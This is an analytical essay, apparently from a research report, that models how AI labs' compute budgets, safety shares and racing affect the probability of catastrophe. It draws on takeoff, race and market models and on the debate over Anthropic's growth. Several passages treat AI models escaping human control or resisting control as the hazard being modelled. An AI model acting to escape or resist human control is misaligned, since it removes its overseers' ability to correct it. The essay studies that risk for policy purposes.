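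By the end, safety researchers have accumulated 1.90 units of knowledge instead of 1.55, which makes the final hazard about 30 percent lower at the same capability and speed. The lab also spends longer with dangerous models in use, but under Gan's equations the extra knowledge outweighs the extra exposure. Cumulative state risk falls by about 17 percent, step risk falls by about 27 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to about 66 percent.

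That gain is a little over two percentage points per month of delay, which is modest for giving up half of all capabilities research.

### Doubling compute at constant shares

Suppose the lab starts the takeoff period with twice as much compute and still doubles it every six months, with the same three shares throughout. Capabilities research speeds up because its pace depends on the amount of compute. Safety research also gets twice as much compute, but in Gan's model, how fast safety researchers learn depends on safety's share, which stays the same. The lab finishes in 14.4 months instead of 18, so its safety researchers have 3.6 fewer months to learn.

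The amount of safety compute also rises within the baseline of Gan's model, though its share stays at 5 percent. Total compute grows eightfold over 18 months, so safety researchers have eight times as much at the end as at the start, but in the model they learn no faster.

The answer depends heavily on whether this is realistic. The next table shows the effect of doubling the lab's compute under Gan's rule and under two alternatives in which learning depends on the ratio of the lab's safety compute to the baseline lab's at the same date. In the first alternative, half of the learning grows with the square root of that ratio and the other half needs no dedicated compute, a split that Gan also uses. In the second, all of the learning grows with the square root. The last column starts from a 25 percent probability of catastrophe, the lower end of the range Gan considers.

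| Scenario | Months | Safety knowledge at the end | Risk if baseline is 75% | Risk if baseline is 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.0 | 1.55 | 75% | 25% |
| Compute doubled, learning depends on share | 14.4 | 1.24 | 82% | 30% |
| Compute doubled, half of learning grows with amount | 14.4 | 1.49 | 75% | 25% |
| Compute doubled, all learning grows with amount | 14.4 | 1.75 | 67% | 20% |

Spending more at a constant share makes the lab more dangerous under Gan's rule, makes almost no difference under the mixed rule, and makes the lab safer if all learning grows with the amount. The lab's safety share and capabilities work are the same in the last three rows, so the results differ only because of whether extra safety compute can make up for lost time.

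There is a case for Gan's rule. Many safety experiments involve running or retraining the lab's own models, which takes more compute as the lab grows. If each experiment needs twice as much compute, a lab with twice the safety compute runs the same number as before. The sequential research that Soares describes would also take the same amount of time, however much the lab spends.

But the amount spent clearly does matter for some safety research. Chen and colleagues' agents found corrections for known faults within hours, at a few dollars an hour, and a lab with more compute could run the same search on more faults. Canale's experiments support this for three of the four faults tested, since the compute needed to correct them rose more slowly than model size. For faults that researchers can already measure, the last two rows of the table seem closer to the truth. Gan's rule seems closer for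 problems that still need new ideas, which are the most likely to matter near the end of the takeoff period, when most of the hazard occurs in the model.

### When slower isn't safer

Slowing down helps in Gan's baseline only because safety researchers learn during the extra time. If they learned nothing during the takeoff period and the baseline risk were still 75 percent, halving capabilities research would raise the risk to about 77 percent, because state risk would rise with no safety progress to offset the increase.

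Delay can add risk even when safety knowledge is growing. Gan gives a case with no step risk and the same state risk at every level of capability. If the hazard starts at 2 percent a month and falls as researchers learn at the baseline rate, the probability of catastrophe is 16.7 percent over 18 months and 17.9 percent over 22.1 months. The extra months are safer than the earlier ones but still carry some risk, and the lab gains nothing by reaching dangerous models later because all its models are equally dangerous.

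This result depends on whether the AI is still dangerous after takeoff. Gan counts hazard only during the takeoff period, assuming that a top-expert AI still under control could help align its successors, so a shorter takeoff means less time in which hazard is counted. If the finished AI remained dangerous, a lab that hurried would reach the dangerous state earlier and stay in it, with less safety knowledge than a slower lab would have had.

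Most people expect stronger models to be more dangerous, which sets the usual picture of AI risk apart from Gan's special case. If they are right, a lab that slows down postpones the worst hazards until it knows more. How much this helps depends on how capable the lab's models are when it slows down. Extra months with a weak model add little state risk and give researchers time to prepare. Extra months with a model already close to escaping control add more, and are worth it only if the research done in them is productive enough.

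### The argument for moving faster

Some economists argue that faster technological progress can make a catastrophe less likely over the whole of the future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start from the case where hazard depends only on the level of technology. The cumulative hazard is then the hazard at each level multiplied by the time the world spends there, added up over all levels:

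X = ∫ δ(A) × (dt/dA) dA

Here A is the level of technology, δ(A) is the hazard at that level, and dt/dA is the time it takes to advance by one unit. The probability of surviving forever is e^(−X). Faster progress makes dt/dA smaller and leaves δ(A) unchanged, so it lowers X.

Suppose the world has to pass through a range of technology that carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year. The probability of a catastrophe along the way is about 18 percent if the passage takes 20 years, and under 10 percent if it takes ten. Stopping inside the range would be the worst choice, because a constant annual risk that never ends makes a catastrophe certain eventually.

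Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this explains why growth can look riskier than it is. Faster progress brings dangerous technologies sooner, so risk may rise in the next few years even though total risk over time falls. This could be a reasonable ground for slowing down for someone who cares mainly about the near future, but not for someone who cares about the long run.

The argument requires the total X to be finite, so hazard must eventually fall fast enough for the world to have some chance of surviving. If X is infinite, catastrophe is certain with or without a temporary acceleration. The argument also assumes that a later slowdown doesn't offset the acceleration. If it does, risk could rise or fall, depending on whether the world spends the extra time at a safer level or a more dangerous one.

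### What the argument needs from safety policy

Safety work complicates the result because it can lower the hazard at a given level of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if safety policy follows a fixed schedule, faster progress can be disastrous. In their example, the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a policy factor that falls over time as (1 + t)^(−2). If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the probability of survival is about 14 percent. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the probability of survival is zero.

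Gan's model with a constant safety share is close to this example. Safety knowledge grows by the same amount each month no matter how fast capabilities advance, so a lab that speeds up has less of it when it reaches each dangerous level of capability. Doubling compute therefore raises risk under Gan's rule, even though the lab spends less time at each of those levels.

In their main case, Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume instead that society chooses its safety policy well over time. Growth then reduces risk in two further ways. A richer society gains less from each extra bit of consumption and has more to lose in a catastrophe, so it gives up a larger fraction of its consumption for safety. People who expect fast growth also value the future more, so they accept a larger sacrifice today. Risk may rise with technology at first and then fall, as some kinds of pollution have done in countries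 that grew rich.

The first of these routes depends on a rising safety share. A lab that keeps its share at 5 percent while its spending grows doesn't meet that condition, and neither does an industry in which competition prevents labs from raising their shares. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result therefore gives such a lab little reason to think its growth is safe. The result would apply better to a lab that raised its safety share as its models became more capable.

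Their argument also weakens if the danger comes from making discoveries rather than from having made them. They consider a hazard proportional to speed^ζ, where ζ (zeta) sets how steeply the hazard rises with speed. The cumulative hazard over a given range of technology is then proportional to speed^(ζ−1). When ζ is 1, as it is for step risk in Gan's model, speed has no direct effect, because doubling it doubles the monthly danger but halves the time spent exposed to it. When ζ is 1.5, doubling the speed raises the cumulative hazard by 41 percent. Nobody has measured ζ for frontier AI, but a value above 1 is plausible if running many risky experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after another, because researchers have less chance to learn from one accident before starting the next experiment.

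## How does one lab's total spending change what its rivals do?

When one lab buys more compute, its rivals become less likely to lead the market. They may respond by speeding up, cutting safety work or giving up the race. A lab's budget can therefore change the risk from its rivals' models. Whether that risk rises or falls depends largely on which lab is spending. In the best-known formal models, labs become less careful when spending narrows the gap between them, though a lab can become more careful if spending puts it far ahead. Evidence from real competitors is scarce. In a recent experiment, people tended to copy a rival's unsafe moves, but falling behind had a weaker effect.

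### Why close rivals cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the standard model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which reflects its talent, money and other resources. It also chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

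A team gets 1 if it succeeds and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. The enmity, e, runs from 0, when a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know one another's capabilities, the winner's safety depends on its lead. Let Δ be the gap in capability between the top two teams. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only with a safety level below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Losing is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up lets the leader win as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, which means

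s ≤ Δ / e

The leader chooses the highest safety level that satisfies this condition, or full safety if its lead is larger than e.

Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.3. The leader can then choose a safety level of 0.6 without losing the race. If it chose 0.8, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.5, and would prefer that to losing, which would be worth 0.4 to it. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the probability of disaster rises from 40 to 80 percent.

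A leader that spends more on capability has more room to be safer because its lead grows. When a runner-up spends more, the leader becomes less safe, even if the runner-up still loses. Lab B, with a twentieth of Lab A's budget, would put little pressure on Lab A, but a new competitor with a budget of 900 units would put a great deal on it.

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, because the top two teams tend to be closer in capability. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average probability of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. If enmity is 0.5, the averages are 42 and 67 percent.

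Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With two teams and enmity at 1, the probability of disaster is 50 percent instead of 67 percent. This is a problem for proposals that labs publish their compute use, because compute is a rough guide to capability. But Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements, and their model doesn't include agreements.

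Sharing the prize would also ease the pressure. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds a pledge to the model, under which the winner gives a fraction τ of its profits to good causes. This multiplies enmity by

(1 − τ) / (1 − τw)

where w measures how much firms dislike seeing the money go to those causes, on the same scale as enmity. If firms pledge half their profits and w is 0.2, enmity falls by 44 percent. A leader with the same narrow lead of 0.1 would then choose a safety level of 0.36 instead of 0.2.

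### More firms, or more resources for each firm

Armstrong and colleagues take each team's capability as given, but Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Safety work delays AGI but makes it less likely to end in catastrophe.

In their model, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. For example, if two firms with 500 units each spent 30 percent on safety, and four firms with 250 units each spent 20 percent, the industry's safety work would fall from 300 units to 200. Competition lowers safety's share even though managers' view of the risk stays the same.

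The model also has a critical market size. With fewer firms than this, each expects to gain from the arrival of AGI, but with more, the firms keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off on average. Dziuda explained in an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

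In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer when there are few firms but more dangerous when their number exceeds the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, part of the reason is that firms with few competitors can use the extra resources for safety as well as speed. That doesn't explain why extra resources increase the danger when there are many firms.

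Timing plausibly explains both results, although this explanation is inferred from the paper's conclusions, not taken from its derivation. A faster firm is more likely to win, but it also makes AGI arrive sooner for everyone. Earlier arrival helps only a firm that expects to gain from AGI.

Suppose AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any year, and firms discount the future by 10 percent a year. If AGI will be worth 100 to a firm on arrival, it is worth 50 today, and making the whole industry 1 percent faster adds about 0.25 to that value. Now suppose extra resources quadruple the industry's speed. AGI is then worth 80 today, but another 1 percent of speed adds only about 0.16. The firm has less reason to hurry, so it can put more of its resources into safety.

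If AGI will instead leave the firm worse off by 100 on average, slowing the industry by 1 percent benefits the firm by about 0.25 before the extra resources arrive and 0.16 afterwards. The firm then has less reason to hold back, so it shifts towards speed. Faster arrival also brings forward both the prize for winning and the harm from a disaster, but these have opposite effects on its choice.

This result makes a limit on compute harder to judge. If there are few firms, taking resources away from all of them could delay AGI but make it more dangerous when it arrives. The critical size would depend on how much firms value winning and how much they fear a catastrophe, both of which are hard to measure.

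The effect of adding competitors is also disputed. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger appears once there are two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. The AGI model, which Polborn co-wrote a year later, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion with different assumptions about how the race works.

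### Cheaper compute for everyone or for one lab

Changes in the price of compute affect every lab's spending at once. Jensen and colleagues study these changes by adding competition to the safety formula used for Labs A and B. Each lab pays for its compute, competes on performance and suffers a loss if any disaster happens. They then use a computer to look for a Nash equilibrium, mostly for two labs. In a Nash equilibrium, no lab would want to change its choices given what the others are doing.

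When the labs are identical, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. The same threshold determines whether a single lab becomes less safe as it grows with a constant safety share, because cheaper compute leads both labs to buy more compute for both safety and performance.

Canale's four exponents were all below 1, which corresponds to θ below α/β. Taken at face value, they imply that cheaper compute for equal labs would improve safety, but the exponents rose with model size.

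Subsidizing compute for only one lab may reduce safety at first, because both labs are still competing. If that lab's compute becomes cheap enough, its rival can hardly compete. The subsidized lab then no longer needs to put its effort into performance and can spend heavily on safety, and the probability of avoiding disaster approaches 100 percent.

The same reasoning affects which lab a government should help if one is better at turning compute into performance. When θ is high, helping the weaker lab catch up makes the race closer, which encourages both labs to cut corners on safety. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidizing the more productive lab is often better in that case. When θ is low, helping the weaker lab can be better, because closer competition no longer forces labs to choose between safety and performance.

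These results are consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion that a large lead can be safer than a narrow one. However, a lab with a large lead becomes safe in the model only because it would lose something in a disaster and knows how to make its systems safer by spending more. If extra spending can't find a hidden fault, as happened in most of Canale's tests, a lab with no competitors could still cause a disaster. The model also leaves out the danger of giving one company so much power.

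### What makes a lab race?

Gan divides the pressure to race into three parts, using the hazard equation from the single-lab model. The calculation starts from a hurdle, which is the reduction in cumulative hazard that would persuade a lab to accept one more month of delay. For N equal labs, the hurdle is

r + (N − 1)r + κ(N − 1)π

The first term is discounting. Labs prefer to earn their profits sooner, and r is the monthly rate at which they discount the future.

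The second term is the harm to others that a lab doesn't count. A lab that slows down by itself bears all the losses from its delay, but the other labs share the benefit.

The last term represents the contest for a commercial prize. The term's size depends on π, the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, and on κ, which sets how much arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning. In the baseline, a lab one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with a one-third chance if all three are level.

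With three labs, a lab accepts another month of delay only if it would lower cumulative hazard by about 0.083. Of this, 0.075 comes from the contest between labs, 0.005 from harm the lab doesn't count, and 0.0025 from discounting. Under a common rule that limits every competing lab equally, the required reduction falls to 0.0025, because no lab can gain an advantage over the others and the labs count the whole reduction in hazard.

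The hurdle rises with each additional lab. In the next table, every lab reserves 5 percent of its compute for safety and can use up to 95 percent for capabilities research. A new lab brings its own compute, and the total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs.

| | Hurdle per month | Compute for capabilities research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
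| Two racing labs | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The labs in all four rows have the same safety share and amount of compute. The risk differs because competition changes how much compute they move from serving customers to capabilities research. Under the common rule that is best for the labs themselves, they almost stop that research and wait for safety knowledge to grow.

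Gan assumed the size of the contest term rather than measuring it, choosing κ so that three labs would put 50 percent of their compute into capabilities research. If arriving early mattered half as much, they would put in only 8 percent, and the probability of catastrophe would be 49 percent. If it mattered twice as much, they would put in 95 percent, the limit.

The share of the improvement credited to the contest also depends on whether the calculation removes the contest or uncounted harm first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the improvement that a common rule achieves. Removing uncounted harm first lowers it to 33 percent, which leaves 39 percent of the improvement for the contest. The order matters because each pressure strengthens the other, since a lab that ignores most of the harm it causes needs less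 of a reward to speed up. The contest's share averages 65 percent over the two orders, but 44 percent if the probability of catastrophe in the race is 25 percent instead of 75.

If labs immediately published all their capabilities research, both pressures in the model would disappear. One lab's spending would advance every lab equally, so no lab could get ahead, and a lab that sped up would bring the danger forward for the whole industry, including itself. The labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan presents this as an ideal case. Real labs would publish late or keep some findings private, which would restore some of the competition, and foreign competitors could use whatever they published.

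### What one lab's restraint achieves

The same model can show what happens if one of three labs slows down and its rivals respond as they like. The last column of the table gives the reduction in risk as a percentage of what a rule holding every lab to the same limit would achieve.

| Restrained lab's compute for capabilities research | Rivals' compute for capabilities research | Probability of catastrophe, one lab restrained | Probability of catastrophe, common rule | Part of the common rule's benefit |
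|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

When one lab nearly stops, its rivals reduce their capabilities research from 50 to 35 percent of their compute, but most of the benefit comes from the restrained lab itself. The probability of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points, from 75 to about 57 percent. It would have fallen to about 61 percent even if the other two labs had stayed at 50 percent, so their response accounts for only about four of those points.

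When one lab slows down, its rivals don't always do the same. Each rival becomes more likely to win, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But in a race of more than two labs, a month's head start also becomes more valuable to each rival, which is a reason to speed up. When N labs are nearly even, the first effect is stronger if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what a lab keeps even if it loses.

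With two labs, that threshold is zero, so the rival always slows. With three labs, it is 3, the same as the value in Gan's baseline, so rivals don't respond to a small change in one lab's pace. With four labs, it is 8, and a prize of the baseline size would give rivals a reason to speed up if they had any compute left to move.

In the baseline, if one lab's budget grew slightly, its two rivals would carry on as before, and the added danger would come almost entirely from the lab that had sped up. The baseline therefore gives little support to the idea that a small increase at one lab leads them all to do research faster and faster, or to the hope that others will follow if one lab holds back a little.

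Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about restraint. They find that if one firm can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too, which may leave everyone better off. However, a lab's safety share is weak evidence of such a commitment because managers can change it within days.

In both models, labs choose once and keep to their choice, but real labs can watch a rival's progress and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any time, and describes a pattern of play in which the leader sometimes pauses but the firm behind always races. That suggests the effect of a lab's spending may depend on its position in the race.

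### An experiment with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested whether people behave this way. They paired 338 participants recruited online. Each played a company racing another to develop a technology, and could see the other's moves, earnings, accumulated risk and progress.

In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also gave a larger immediate payoff, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. The player who had gone furthest won a 100-unit prize, which tied players split.

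A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. In the 60 percent group, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and the results supported neither. People facing a 90 percent maximum didn't choose Safe significantly more often than people facing 60 percent. People's willingness to take risks, measured in a separate test, didn't predict their choices either.

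The results about competition come from unplanned analyses. People were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had just chosen it. For a player who was level with their opponent and had chosen Safe in the previous round, an opponent's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8 to 1.9. This effect was clear in every version of the analysis that included it.

The effect of falling behind was less certain than the title suggests. If both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 percent. That result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out each player's first move. A lead didn't seem to make players more careful if they had just chosen Unsafe.

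The experiment is reasonable evidence that unsafe moves can spread between competitors, but it can't show that competition caused people to take risks in the first place, because it had no comparison group without rivals. The setbacks also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a catastrophe at a frontier lab would hurt its competitors and everyone else. People playing a few rounds for small sums may behave differently from executives who answer to boards and investors.

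Frontier labs have sometimes written a similar response into their policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, allowed the company to relax its safeguards if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase overall risk. Anthropic's policy at the time contained a similar provision.

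The reasoning behind these provisions is strongest for misuse, because a company prevents less harm by refusing dangerous help that criminals can already get from another company's model. The reasoning is much weaker for loss of control, because each poorly controlled model adds another chance for something to go wrong. These provisions also allow a well-funded lab with weak safeguards to lower its competitors' standards just by releasing a model.

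### When customers pay for safety

Competition can also push companies towards safety, if unsafe products cost them money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. Tsoy's example is travel agencies with AI chatbots. A chatbot lowers an agency's costs, but if it gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the agencies and the supplier can pay for more safety training, which makes such accidents rarer.

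In this model, competing businesses generally invest more in safety than would maximize their combined profits. A business with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can win customers from its rivals. It counts those customers as a gain even though its rivals lose them.

Suppose two agencies offer services that are partial substitutes, and their profits follow Tsoy's formula. Serving a customer costs each agency 0.40, including the average cost of accidents, on a scale where 1 is the most anyone would pay. In a market of a million customers, each earns 57,600. If safety training lowers one agency's cost to 0.35, its profit rises by about 13,500 and its rival's falls by about 3,200. The agency would therefore pay up to about 13,500 for training that raises their combined profit by only about 10,400.

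Taking customers from rivals also drives the race in Gan's model, where it rewards speed. In Tsoy's model, it rewards safety, because customers and businesses notice accidents and respond to them. Jensen and colleagues rely on the same idea in their example of self-driving cars, which have to be safe to sell at all.

The argument is weaker for frontier labs, which are in the position of the supplier. Tsoy finds that the supplier may invest too little in safety because it must bargain with the businesses over its fee. The businesses keep part of the benefit from a safer AI model, while the supplier pays the full cost of training. Tsoy's main model also has only one supplier, so it doesn't cover how rival labs would respond to one another's spending.

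Tsoy's analysis covers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophic risks. Customers may quickly leave a company whose chatbot insults them or gives bad advice. But they can't easily tell whether a model would resist human control if it became more capable, and after a catastrophe it would be too late to switch suppliers. A lab that responds to its customers could therefore spend more on safety each year and still put very little of the money into preventing catastrophes.

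## Does a safety-minded lab lower risk by growing?

Suppose Lab B grows from 50 units to 1,000, the size of Lab A, and its safety share falls from 40 to 20 percent. It now spends 200 units on safety, ten times as much as before and four times as much as Lab A, and 800 on capabilities, up from 30. Whether this makes a disaster less likely depends mostly on what Lab A does. Risk falls if Lab B takes Lab A's place. It can rise if Lab A carries on as before, and it rises further if Lab A cuts safety to keep up. Safety researchers disagree about which of these best describes the effect of Anthropic, which presents itself as a safety-minded lab, and there is little direct evidence to settle it.

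### Lab B at the size of Lab A

Under the safety formula from Jensen and colleagues, with α and β at 0.5, the enlarged Lab B's odds of avoiding a disaster are at least twice Lab A's for any θ of zero or more. But if θ is above about 0.7, Lab B is more dangerous than it was when it was small. At θ = 1, its odds of avoiding a disaster are 39 percent lower than before it grew.

The next table gives the chance of no disaster when θ is 1 and safety work is at the more productive of the two levels used earlier (A = 10).

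| | Only the winner can cause a disaster | Each lab is a separate source |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A and the small Lab B | 73% | 62% |
| Lab B grows, Lab A carries on | 76% | 58% |
| Lab B grows, Lab A shrinks by half | 77% | 58% |
| Lab B grows, Lab A leaves the race | 83% | 83% |
| Lab B grows, Lab A cuts its safety share from 5% to 2% | 70% | 49% |

Lab B's growth lowers risk slightly if risk comes only from the lab that wins, even when Lab A doesn't react, because Lab B, the safer lab, wins 48 percent of the time instead of 15 percent. But if each lab is a separate source of danger, Lab B's growth raises risk. Halving Lab A's size makes little difference, because at θ = 1 a smaller lab that spends the same share on safety is just as dangerous. Risk falls substantially only if Lab A leaves altogether.

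Growth raises the risk in both columns if Lab A cuts its safety share to 2 percent in order to compete. Even if Lab A did not react, growth would raise the risk in both columns if Lab B's safety share fell below about 9 percent.

### Reasons for a careful lab to grow

One argument for growth is that safety researchers need powerful models to study. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). He wrote that safety and capabilities often have to advance together, and that OpenAI had done its best safety work with its most capable models. He added that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should rise.

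Lab B fails that test if the ratio compares spending, because its safety spending per 100 units of capabilities spending drops from 67 to 25. It could still pass if the ratio compares safety progress with capabilities progress. If both kinds of progress rise with the square root of spending, the ratio rises only if Lab B's safety research becomes more than 1.6 times as productive relative to its capabilities research. Access to stronger models might raise its relative productivity that much, but nobody has measured the effect.

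Some safety research doesn't need a frontier lab. Chen and colleagues' agents developed their training methods on small, openly available models, and the methods still worked on larger ones. Outsiders can also study frontier models if a lab gives them access, so a careful lab doesn't have to build its own if its competitors will let it study theirs.

A large lab may also influence how other companies and governments behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith, who joined the company in November 2025, says a frontier lab is well placed to set an example for the industry, publish alignment research on its own models, show the public what dangerous behaviour looks like, and argue for regulation with inside knowledge of the technology. CA23, a pseudonymous writer who is mostly critical of Anthropic, agrees in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026) that commercial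 success is extremely useful for influencing policy, and thinks the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

But practices can also get worse across an industry. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. People disagree about whether military work is wrong, but the change shows that a safety-minded lab doesn't always keep a restriction long enough for others to follow.

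The remaining argument, which matters most in the table above, is that a careful lab displaces others. Kouteiheika, a Hacker News commenter, quotes an Anthropic text that calls the company's position "a calculated bet". Anthropic expects somebody to build powerful AI whatever it does, and would rather see careful labs in the lead than "cede that ground" to others. That phrase implies that room for developers is limited, so that one developer's gain leaves less for the rest. But if investors will fund as many frontier labs as can find chips and staff, a careful lab can join without displacing another.

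Amodei (2026) argues more broadly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see what is happening inside them, and whether they are willing to hold a model back. This is a good reason to want every developer to be careful, but it supports adding a careful developer only if the newcomer changes what the others do or takes their place.

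### How growth might make things worse

In the race models, adding a lab tends to increase the competitive pressure on every lab, although Polborn's model of dangerous technologies is an exception. Former Anthropic employees describe the same pressure inside the company.

Zarkesh (2026), who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and later led a research infrastructure team there, describes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* how the company's aims changed. The company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up. Zarkesh writes that people there eventually came to think it desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

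Zarkesh believes that Anthropic sped up the race in several ways. It advanced the frontier, its progress pushed OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement, and Chinese developers learned from its models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Zarkesh saw Anthropic's side directly and has since had hundreds of conversations with people outside it, including staff at other labs. The account is therefore worth taking seriously, but it is still one person's judgement of why rivals acted as they did.

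The letter also explains how growth could gradually reduce a lab's safety share even if everyone there still cares about safety. If staff believe that their lab will do more good than its competitors, keeping it ahead seems like a moral duty, and they can defend each compromise on safety as a way to serve safety. They also have a reason to think badly of their competitors, because the more they trust OpenAI, the harder it is to justify racing against it. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong the case had to be before Anthropic would risk falling behind.

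In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026), who left to join METR, writes that competition pushes every frontier lab to spend too little on safety because falling behind would do it too much harm. If so, Lab B's 40 percent may partly reflect its small size, because a lab with no chance of leading gives up much less by spending heavily on safety than a lab that is level with Lab A.

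Anthropic's record on this is mixed. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. Later that year it made what Zarkesh calls meaningful sacrifices: it placed outside evaluators within the company, moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety, and delayed its next frontier pretraining run. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also reports a delay. A lab under competitive pressure can evidently still raise its safety share. But we can't tell from Anthropic's 6 percent figure for one week in July whether its share fell as the company grew.

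Staying ahead may also reduce risk less than people expect. CA23 thinks Anthropic's strategy is to race to the most capable AI it believes it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research, but expects that lead to be less than a month. In Gan's baseline, a month of safety research lowers all later hazard by about 8 percent, which is a small benefit if the lab had to speed up the whole industry to get it.

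Carlsmith raises another concern: Anthropic may be taking up too much of the safety community's talent. Suppose Lab B's safety spending rises by 180 units, but half of that pays for people who would otherwise have done equally useful safety work at universities, nonprofits or other labs. The net gain is then 90 units. This loss of safety work elsewhere is an argument against growth, to be weighed against the benefit of displacing careless rivals.

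### The November statement

On 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised an open statement against the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026) accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. The statement concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

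*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the organisers' accusations that Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement to investors as an advantage while warning the public about it, weakened its safety policy, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The lobbying accusation bears directly on the case for growth, because if a large lab uses its influence to weaken laws, its size makes the problem worse.

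The signers are an unusually broad group. They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart, and Nate Soares, who argued that some alignment research can't be hurried. They also include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said the signers all see a danger in a company that comes to believe its dominance is good for everyone.

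People who agree on that can disagree about nearly everything else, including whether AI development should slow down. The broad support is therefore better evidence of distrust in Anthropic than of agreement about how its growth affects risk. The statement also doesn't address whether the world would be safer if another company held Anthropic's position. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that a company can be the best available and still fall short of what the situation requires. Much of the public argument treats these two judgements as one.

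### Should safety researchers leave?

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks people who put safety first should leave frontier labs. His open letter of 8 October 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, is addressed to researchers he trained and others who learned from his work. He grants that there are real reasons to stay, chiefly that lab employees have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of shipping the next model. He also rejects each American lab's belief that it must win the race because only it would use the technology morally.

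Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design and where these researchers could work instead. He therefore has an interest in recruiting them. The governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work, which partly answers the objection that serious safety research is possible only at a frontier lab, although that is small next to what those labs spend on compute.

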